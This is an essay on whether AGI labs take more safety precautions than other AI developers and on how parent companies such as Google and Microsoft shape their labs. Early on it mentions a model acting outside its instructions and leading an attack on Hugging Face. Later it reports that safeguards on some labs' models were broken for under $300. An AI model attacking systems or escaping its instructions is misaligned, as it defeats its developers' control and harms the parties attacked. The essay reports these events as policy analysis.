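Some have proposed that AI companies keep future frontier models for internal use. The companies could still sell products in science, mathematics and business that draw on such a model, without giving customers the model itself. This would make the model harder for criminals to misuse, but it would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else had and give outside researchers less chance to find the model's faults. The companies could also keep using the model to build its successor.

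OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about internal models, because withholding a model protects the public mainly from customers who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model that acts outside its instructions while the lab is training or testing it. Withholding would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it.

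## Do AGI labs take more precautions than other developers?

In 2023, experts on AI safety largely agreed about which precautions an AGI lab should take. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 people, mostly from labs, universities and non-profit groups, to rate 50 possible practices, and 51 people (55.4%) responded.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice. Seven practices had the support of 98%:

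- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- having outsiders audit models
- red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses
- restricting how customers may use a model
- monitoring how they do use it
- reviewing research internally before publishing it

Respondents were less supportive of some practices that could make a lab lose its lead. About one in six (16.2%) disagreed that labs should avoid sudden jumps in capability, and notifying other labs had the lowest average support of all the practices.

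Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so they probably heard from few sceptics of the field. They also didn't ask which practices a lab should keep if it couldn't adopt them all. AGI lab staff supported the practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Most of the practices would suit any company that builds general-purpose models, so it is reasonable to ask whether IBM follows them too.

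### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must have certain safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should stop developing or releasing the model. Some laws now require large developers to have a framework, but each company still writes its own and can revise it.

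Twelve companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, with 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance. OpenAI followed with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, came last with 8%.

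These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

Cohere's framework is one hint that aiming for AGI changes which dangers companies consider. It leaves out the risk that AI systems could act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that research on this is too immature. A company trying to build a fully autonomous system would have trouble defending that position. But in SaferAI's evaluation, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi that is not usually counted among the AGI labs, came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

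The scores also cover only what companies have written down. xAI scored 16%, close to the median, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) despite promising to share such results. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific danger thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, omitted them.

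### Weaker promises to pause

In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards. It replaced this policy with a third version in February 2026. The panel of seven experts who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) regard the new version as a retreat from that promise and want Anthropic to reverse the change.

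OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would publicly announce any such change and make it only if it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The panel also objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

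Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 safety framework that it would pause work or take other protective steps if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear who inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

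The panel concludes that all three companies and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this is happening before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

A lab has a serious argument for making a pause depend on what its competitors do. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one lab stops, the chance falls only to 7.8%, and that lab loses its place at the frontier. But every lab can reason this way, so all five carry on and the risk stays at 9.6%.

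Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has weakened its policy or sensibly updated it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often don't publish a list of changes with reasons for them. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

Labs' own frameworks can evidently still affect what they do. OpenAI's pause in July 2026 was partly a response to Astra's "Critical" rating under the company's framework, although it took the Hugging Face break-in as well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe, which seems too sweeping. The panel's evidence ends on June 3, before the pause.

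### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). Mistral, a French company whose chief executive has dismissed talk of AGI, came last with 0.33.

xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) also failed, and both say they want to build AGI, which weakens the apparent case that AGI labs take more precautions. All nine companies make general-purpose models, so the index can't be used to compare any of them with a narrow developer.

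The panel was harshest about existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. No company scored above a D+, and the panel called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The leading AGI labs are ahead of the others in this area, but they are also trying hardest to build such AI.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators. If this biases the grades, we expect it to lower them for the companies most committed to AGI, but three of those companies still ranked highest.

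### IBM and Midjourney

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores both AGI labs and other developers, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information that a company makes public. The average across 13 companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made some requirements stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for last place.

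| | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 100 | 95 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 14 | 14 |
| Risks | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 100% | 57% | 43% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Sources of training data | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power used | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

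IBM leads Anthropic by 49 points, and at least 31 of those come from what went into the model, such as data, computing power and cost. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to hide these things, including copyright lawsuits. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI score the same on safeguards in the model. However, IBM was the only company whose risk tests outsiders could reproduce, which matters for safety.

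Four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, are AGI labs, while IBM and AI21 Labs are not.

IBM's openness probably has more to do with its customers than with its lack of interest in AGI. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Those businesses take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they want to know more about it. IBM also has less to keep secret, since it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model.

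Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Midjourney and xAI share nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce those risks. Midjourney makes an image generator and xAI wants to build AGI, so neither a narrow product nor the goal of AGI guarantees that a company will explain its precautions.

### Safety information about AI agents

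AGI labs and ordinary software companies now sell AI agents that do similar work, which allows another comparison. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public information on 30 widely used agents for eight kinds of safety information about each. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

Information was missing for 66% of the entries on agents for business workflows, 60% of those on browser agents and 44% of those on chat assistants. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, was the only product with at least some information in all eight categories. The researchers could document testing by outsiders for only three agents, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2023, 98% of the surveyed experts said that AGI labs should have outsiders audit their models.

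The business software companies mostly offer certificates instead, which show that they protect customers' data and follow security procedures. These matter to customers who are worried about leaks, but they're weak evidence of whether an agent will do something harmful with the access it has. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, hired a firm to try to break into its agent product, but hasn't published the method or the results.

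HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot can't inspect how those models work, and OpenAI can't foresee everything HubSpot's customers will ask the agents to do. Even if each company takes reasonable precautions with its own part, the finished agent might go untested in the setting where a customer uses it.

AGI labs don't always do better in this index either. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab pursuing AGI, provided one of the eight kinds of information. So did the company behind Manus, an agent that runs on other firms' models.

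### Differences among the AGI labs

The results vary widely between AGI labs. The table below includes Amazon and Microsoft as AGI labs because each has a unit that aims to build AGI. It also includes Magic, a coding start-up that says it wants to build safe AGI.

| Evaluation | AGI labs: average (range) | Other companies: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues | 21.4% (11–34%) | 14.5% (8–24%) |
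| Safety practices, Future of Life Institute | 1.39 (0.47–2.66) | 0.33 (Mistral only) |
| Transparency, Wan and colleagues | 33 (14–46) | 53 (14–95) |

AGI labs do better on average than other developers in the first two evaluations and worse in the third. In all three, the gap between the best and worst AGI labs is larger than the gap between the averages for AGI labs and other developers. This comparison is rough because the groups are small and the range within a group is often large compared with the difference between group averages. Still, a customer or regulator would learn more about a developer's precautions from knowing which company it is than from knowing whether it is an AGI lab.

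A test of the safeguards themselves found a similar split. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that breaking the safeguards on models from xAI and Google cost less than $300, while those on models from Anthropic and OpenAI held.

### What the indices miss

All of these indices depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. A company may also score well for a good policy that it ignores. The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind when Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, but it was well behind in the AI Safety Index, which also considers research and behaviour.

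Transparency scores depend partly on how much work a company puts into answering the questions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. IBM prepared its own report, but the researchers had to look for the information on Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI themselves. One company that declined to take part said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, which shows how easily such a survey can miss firms outside the main group.

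Many of the criteria also suit large labs. An image generator can't plan a cyberattack, so its maker has no reason to write a policy about one. The agent index excludes products built for a single field, such as Harvey's legal tools.

Narrow developers may also have to meet regulatory requirements that none of these indices count. In the United States, a company that makes software for reading medical scans generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration that the software works before selling it. Carmakers have to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. These rules give regulators the kind of information that AGI labs have mostly been free to keep private. They don't guarantee caution, as Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot shows.

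The best direct comparison with narrow developers comes from biology. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in nearly all the leading general-purpose language models but in very few narrow biology models. Many of the narrow models probably don't need safeguards, though the tools in RAND's "Red" category may.

AGI labs seem to take more precautions against the misuse of biology than most narrow developers do. This doesn't make them safer overall, because a general model can help with many more kinds of harm than a protein model can. Its developer therefore needs more safeguards to reach the same level of risk.

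### What incident reports can add

Incident databases collect reports of AI systems that have caused harm or nearly done so. They can be useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for and for checking whether a company fixed a reported problem, but they are much less useful for judging which companies are more careful.

Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied. The eight include Claude Code and ChatGPT, whose developers publish some of the most safety information, and Manus, whose developer publishes some of the least. Popular products attract more security researchers and journalists. Companies that search their own records, as Anthropic did, also tend to report more incidents.

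Raw incident counts don't account for how much people use each product. Suppose one company has 10 reported incidents in a billion sessions and another has 2 in 10 million. The second company's rate is 20 times higher. AI companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate these rates, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they studied gave detailed usage statistics for its main model.

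Incident data is even less informative about catastrophes. If a certain kind of disaster hasn't happened in four years, and its probability was constant over that time, we can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about three times every four years on average. That rules out almost none of the rates people worry about, and the probability has surely changed, since the models have changed so much.

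Incident reporting may improve. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US government's Super Intelligence Force gave one of its members, Emil Michael, the job of setting up ways to report incidents in October 2026. The reports could be used to compare AGI labs with narrow developers only if both had to report how much people use their products as well as what goes wrong.

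## Does belonging to a larger corporation make an AGI lab safer?

Ownership might explain some of the differences in how careful AGI labs are. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google. OpenAI is a separate company with Microsoft as a major shareholder, and xAI belongs to a group of companies that Elon Musk controls. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent, got the two best grades in the AI Safety Index, and Google DeepMind came third. But three companies are far too few to show that having a parent makes a lab less careful. The labs' histories are more useful because they include several occasions when a lab disagreed with its parent or main investor.

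### Four channels of influence

A parent company can affect a lab's risks in at least four ways, and each can work in either direction.

| Channel | How it could lower risk | How it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | The lab can delay a release without running out of cash | The lab can train stronger models sooner, and comes to depend on the parent |
| Product deadlines | A parent with other products can afford to launch late | Launch dates cut testing short |
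| Regulators and lawsuits | The parent has more to lose from an accident | The parent can afford to fight rules and absorb fines |
| Power to overrule the lab | The parent can stop a reckless lab | The parent can push a cautious lab to go faster |

Lawsuits might make a large company more careful than a start-up because it can pay for more of the damage it causes. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a court would make the company pay for all of it. A company worth $2 trillion faces an expected bill of $1 billion, so it would gain by spending $500 million on a precaution that removed the risk. A start-up worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is only $100 million, and it would lose money on the same precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

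The example assumes the parent has to pay. A shareholder such as Microsoft can normally lose only what it invested, so a corporation that keeps its lab in a separate company may be able to protect most of its other assets. Lawsuits also do little to deter companies from risking a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

### DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026) puts the price at around $650 million, while *DeepMind and Google*, in The Economist's magazine 1843, puts it at $600 million. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered money and computing power that the founders would have struggled to find elsewhere.

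The founders sold DeepMind on the understanding that Google wouldn't put its technology to military use, and Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. According to 9to5Google, which summarised the 1843 article, the two companies also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. This contract would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

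This was a strong promise about a system that didn't exist, but it did much less about anything DeepMind built in the meantime. It also depended on a board that the public learned of only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind was still refusing to name the board's members, describe its discussions or confirm that it had officially met, according to an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, a research institute in Oxford.

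*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened in private. Mallaby spent more than 30 hours talking to Hassabis, but also drew on critics and rivals, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who later fell out with Hassabis. An oversight meeting in 2015 went badly. Musk, one of the outsiders involved in the oversight effort, helped to found OpenAI that December, partly because he didn't trust Google with AGI. People who know enough about AI to oversee a lab often have their own plans for the technology, and DeepMind had shared its thinking with a future competitor.

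DeepMind's leaders then proposed a more formal arrangement, a nine-member board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, a motion would need five votes. The independents would then decide any dispute in which DeepMind's and Alphabet's members voted as opposing blocs, because either side would need at least two of them to win.

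Such a board would have had weaknesses. Whoever chose its independent members could have biased its decisions. Alphabet would also still have paid for the computers, and a board that can forbid a company to use a model can't easily make it fund the next one.

Sundar Pichai, who was then running Google but not yet Alphabet, objected to the proposal in 2016, and Google had substantial reasons. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) recounts that Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future and that Alphabet had put billions of dollars into it. Under the proposal, Alphabet could be outvoted six to three on what to do with research it had paid for, and its shareholders could reasonably ask why it had bought DeepMind.

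The negotiations continued for several more years. DeepMind's managers wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

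That board can still catch mistakes, since executives want to avoid a scandal as much as scientists do. But it can't resolve the problem DeepMind had raised, that Google's commercial interests might conflict with the public's safety. Nobody knows whether the nine-member board would have handled such a conflict better, though it would have included people who didn't work for Google.

### Catching up with ChatGPT

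After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Hassabis, who became head of the combined unit, told staff in a note that the aims were to make faster progress and to develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023).

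The 2023 merger gave DeepMind more researchers and influence, but it also made the lab responsible for Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. A research lab can miss a deadline without many people noticing, but after the merger, delays at DeepMind also delayed Google's products.

Under this pressure, safety reporting can lag behind a release, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to all free users because it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". TIME reports that the model card came out 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. In a 17-page document added on April 28, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking.

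That August, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside organisations that test each model.

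Google said it had kept its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks. Its head of product for Gemini had said in April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run its safety tests. It is debatable whether Google broke the letter of its promise, because the pledge the parliamentarians relied on, to "publicly report" on models, sets no deadline.

Google's late reporting doesn't mean it tested late, and we have no evidence that it skipped its own tests. More seriously, Google gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. The institute's findings could no longer affect the decision to launch, although Google could still have withdrawn or changed the model.

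We can't blame any of this on Google's ownership of the lab, though, because independent labs were doing the same. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days late as well. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. Competition between companies seems a better explanation than pressure from a parent. Google didn't wait, even though having a parent company should, if anything, make waiting easier.

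### Hassabis moves from chief executive to chair

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. DeepMind therefore no longer has its own chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

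Hassabis and Pichai both gave AGI as the reason for Hassabis's move from DeepMind CEO to a new role. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*. Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping AGI's future. Hassabis would keep advising Pichai and the lab's leaders, and would spend more time on Isomorphic Labs.

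But the change also followed a bad few months for the business. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but had missed three deadlines by early August. Noam Shazeer, a Gemini leader, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) adds that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been working to motivate staff, as he had after ChatGPT appeared.

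Some people at Google hoped the change would make the lab more commercial. A source told Reuters that senior leaders of Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, were pleased about Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected him to steer Gemini towards products. People who had worked with Hassabis said he often put science ahead of making money, although his allies at Google disputed that he had neglected the business.

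In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied that power was moving from London to its headquarters in California, and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. But *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Google as concentrating its AI leadership in California.

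The effect on safety became clearer a month later, in September, when Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down but no longer ran the development of Gemini. He could advise Kavukcuoglu and Pichai to go slower, and they may well listen, but he couldn't order a slowdown. The people who supported the idea at OpenAI and Anthropic were still running their companies.

Google decided in August to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some staff worried that the team would become less independent and find it harder to identify risks in new models.

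One reasonable argument for such a move is that a team outside DeepMind doesn't report to the people whose models it reviews. Banks and airlines normally separate inspectors from the people they inspect. But an inspector in the lobbying department works for people whose job is to make the company look good to governments. If the team had reported independently to Alphabet's board, it would have had the same separation without that conflict.

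### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026, Google signed a contract that lets the US Department of Defense run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose. This was the clearest test of who had the final say at DeepMind. Nolan reports that over 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai in an open letter to reconsider. They feared that the military would use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, argued against the deal inside the company for months and resigned in June.

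After staff protests in 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that wording in February 2025, removing an important obstacle to its later deal with the Pentagon. Some DeepMind employees in London responded to the deal by trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a British conciliation service.

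It is debatable whether the contract made the world less safe. Some people think democratic governments should have the best AI, and the contract did contain restrictions, although Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, called them "meaningless weasel words". Either way, DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out military use when they sold the company, and 12 years later their staff had no way under the arrangement to hold the company to that.

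OpenAI, which has no parent company, made a similar deal with the Pentagon, as did xAI. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, Nolan reports. Independence allowed Anthropic to refuse but didn't lead OpenAI to do so. A parent like Google, with many other government contracts, has more to lose from a refusal, which may be why this channel worked against the lab's safety staff.

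### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI's leaders tried to solve the same problem without selling the company. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI said it needed a great deal of money for computing power. Building a product was the obvious way to pay for it, OpenAI said, but "that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

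Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contained a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached. Willison (2026) collects the changing versions of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | How the parties would know AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide | Its commercial rights to the technology |
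| 2023, as later reported | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Its commercial rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an expert panel would verify it | Exclusive rights, its share of revenue and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nothing |

The original clause was meant to keep an investor from controlling the most powerful system OpenAI might build. Microsoft could earn money from everything short of AGI, but OpenAI's non-profit board would decide how to use AGI itself and could put the public ahead of profit. The clause also protected OpenAI while AGI was still far off. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which gave it leverage over Microsoft, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

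The contract's reliance on a definition of AGI was a real weakness. People can argue for years about whether a given model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI had a financial reason to say yes and Microsoft had one to say no, and neither reason had anything to do with whether the model was safe.

The profit test made the question easier to answer but undermined the clause's purpose. The $100 billion was the total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, so Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. A very profitable but unremarkable assistant could have met that test, while a model that could take over most human work would have failed it if it had no prospect of earning that much.

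In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel, rather than OpenAI alone, would judge whether AGI had been reached. This is a sensible arrangement when both sides have money at stake. The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's summary doesn't specify the guardrails. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, among other things, but it would have kept its rights to the models. The clause had therefore lost most of its protective effect about six months before it ended.

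A joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026 confirmed that the October terms still applied. On April 27 the companies changed them again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a licence until 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the same interpretation and reports that the payments are 20% of revenue.

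When Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion had no effect on the contract with Microsoft under its new terms. Under the 2019 terms, it could have been worth many billions of dollars. Removing that incentive is an improvement because OpenAI's leaders can more easily say what they think their models can do. The new terms also let OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies, so Microsoft has less power over it.

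The arrangement no longer has any point at which it must change because the technology has become too powerful for ordinary commercial terms. A better clause might have depended on dangerous abilities instead of AGI, because evaluators can test for those abilities but can't agree on what counts as AGI. It could also have limited both companies, since nothing in the original stopped OpenAI itself from misusing AGI.

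### Influence without ownership

Microsoft affected OpenAI's behaviour without owning a majority of the company. OpenAI at first relied exclusively on Microsoft for cloud computing (Associated Press, *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share*, 2026). In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, which helped him return within days.

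The Bing test was small, and nobody has linked it to any harm. But the joint board existed to review such releases beforehand, and Microsoft went ahead without it. A lab that licenses its models to a much bigger company needs a way to enforce its safety process at that company. OpenAI could hardly threaten to cut Microsoft off, because Microsoft supplied all its computers.

OpenAI now has more suppliers but also far bigger bills. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI paid for all of that from sales, after giving Microsoft 20% of its revenue, it would need sales of $312.5 billion. The real figure would be lower, because the payments to Microsoft are now capped and OpenAI can also raise money from investors. Still, a commitment of that size gives an independent company a strong reason to keep releasing products, even without pressure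 from shareholders.

### Microsoft's own superintelligence team

The October 2025 agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI arrived, its models would have to stay under limits on computing power. OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have constrained Microsoft for a while.

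Nine days after that agreement, Microsoft announced its superintelligence team and put Suleyman in charge. He spent years trying to limit Google's control of DeepMind and now leads a similar project inside another large corporation. He calls its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control, and he has said that Microsoft would stop work on a system that threatened to escape that control.

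Microsoft also produced a draft code of conduct in September 2026. Written rules make it easier for staff and outsiders to notice when the company breaks them. But DeepMind's experience suggests that it matters who could enforce such a code against Microsoft's management. If nobody outside the company can, Microsoft could drop an inconvenient rule, as Google dropped its weapons pledge.

Loosening the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft also turned an investor into a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, adding a competitor usually raises the chance of disaster. Keeping the old clause would not necessarily have prevented this, because an investor with no rights to AGI might have had an even stronger reason to build its own.

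### xAI inside Musk's companies

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with his social network, X, in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. xAI now has a large parent with valuable assets to protect, but Musk controls both companies, so the parent doesn't provide an independent check on his decisions. At Google, Pichai and Hassabis could at least disagree about what DeepMind should do.

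xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card came in July 2025, when it already belonged with X but had no larger corporation above it. Joining SpaceX therefore can't explain that lapse.

xAI's connection with X made harm from its model, Grok, easier to regulate. Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under a law that covers social networks, and X restricted the feature. That law might not have applied if xAI had sold the same model only to businesses. But the connection with X had already made the harm worse by giving millions of people easy access to the feature and somewhere to post the results.

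### What the money bought

A rich parent company should be able to protect a lab from the pressure to release models too early. Google planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, and most of its income comes from products other than its AI models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without having the best one.

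Google had enough money to miss three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro without endangering the company, but its managers and investors still didn't want to wait. DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding, and no one has suggested that Google was waiting for safety tests. The engineers also described 60-hour weeks and a constant feeling of having to catch up. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% to 5% on the news of the August reshuffle.

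Leaving was also harder for DeepMind because, by the time the talks ended in 2021, it needed far more computing power than it could have bought with its own income. Even people who leave Google can still depend on its parent company, Alphabet. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a research company. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let them make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, but Alphabet is a founding investor and supplies its cloud computing.

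On this evidence, funding from parent companies has done more to speed up AGI research than to make it more careful. That could change if a parent company tied its funding to safety, for example by refusing to pay for a larger training run until outsiders had tested the previous model. Neither Google nor Microsoft has announced such a condition.

### Did the fear of lawsuits make Google careful?

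The best evidence that a large parent can reduce risk predates ChatGPT. Engineers at Google, including Shazeer, had built a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, but Google declined to release it because it didn't meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Google had a search engine and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less to lose.

Google's caution didn't keep such chatbots away from the public for long. Shazeer left to co-found Character.AI, and Google later became a defendant in the lawsuits over that company's chatbots. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google hurried to release its own chatbots. A parent company's fear of lawsuits seems to slow a lab down only when the company has no greater fear, such as losing its main business.

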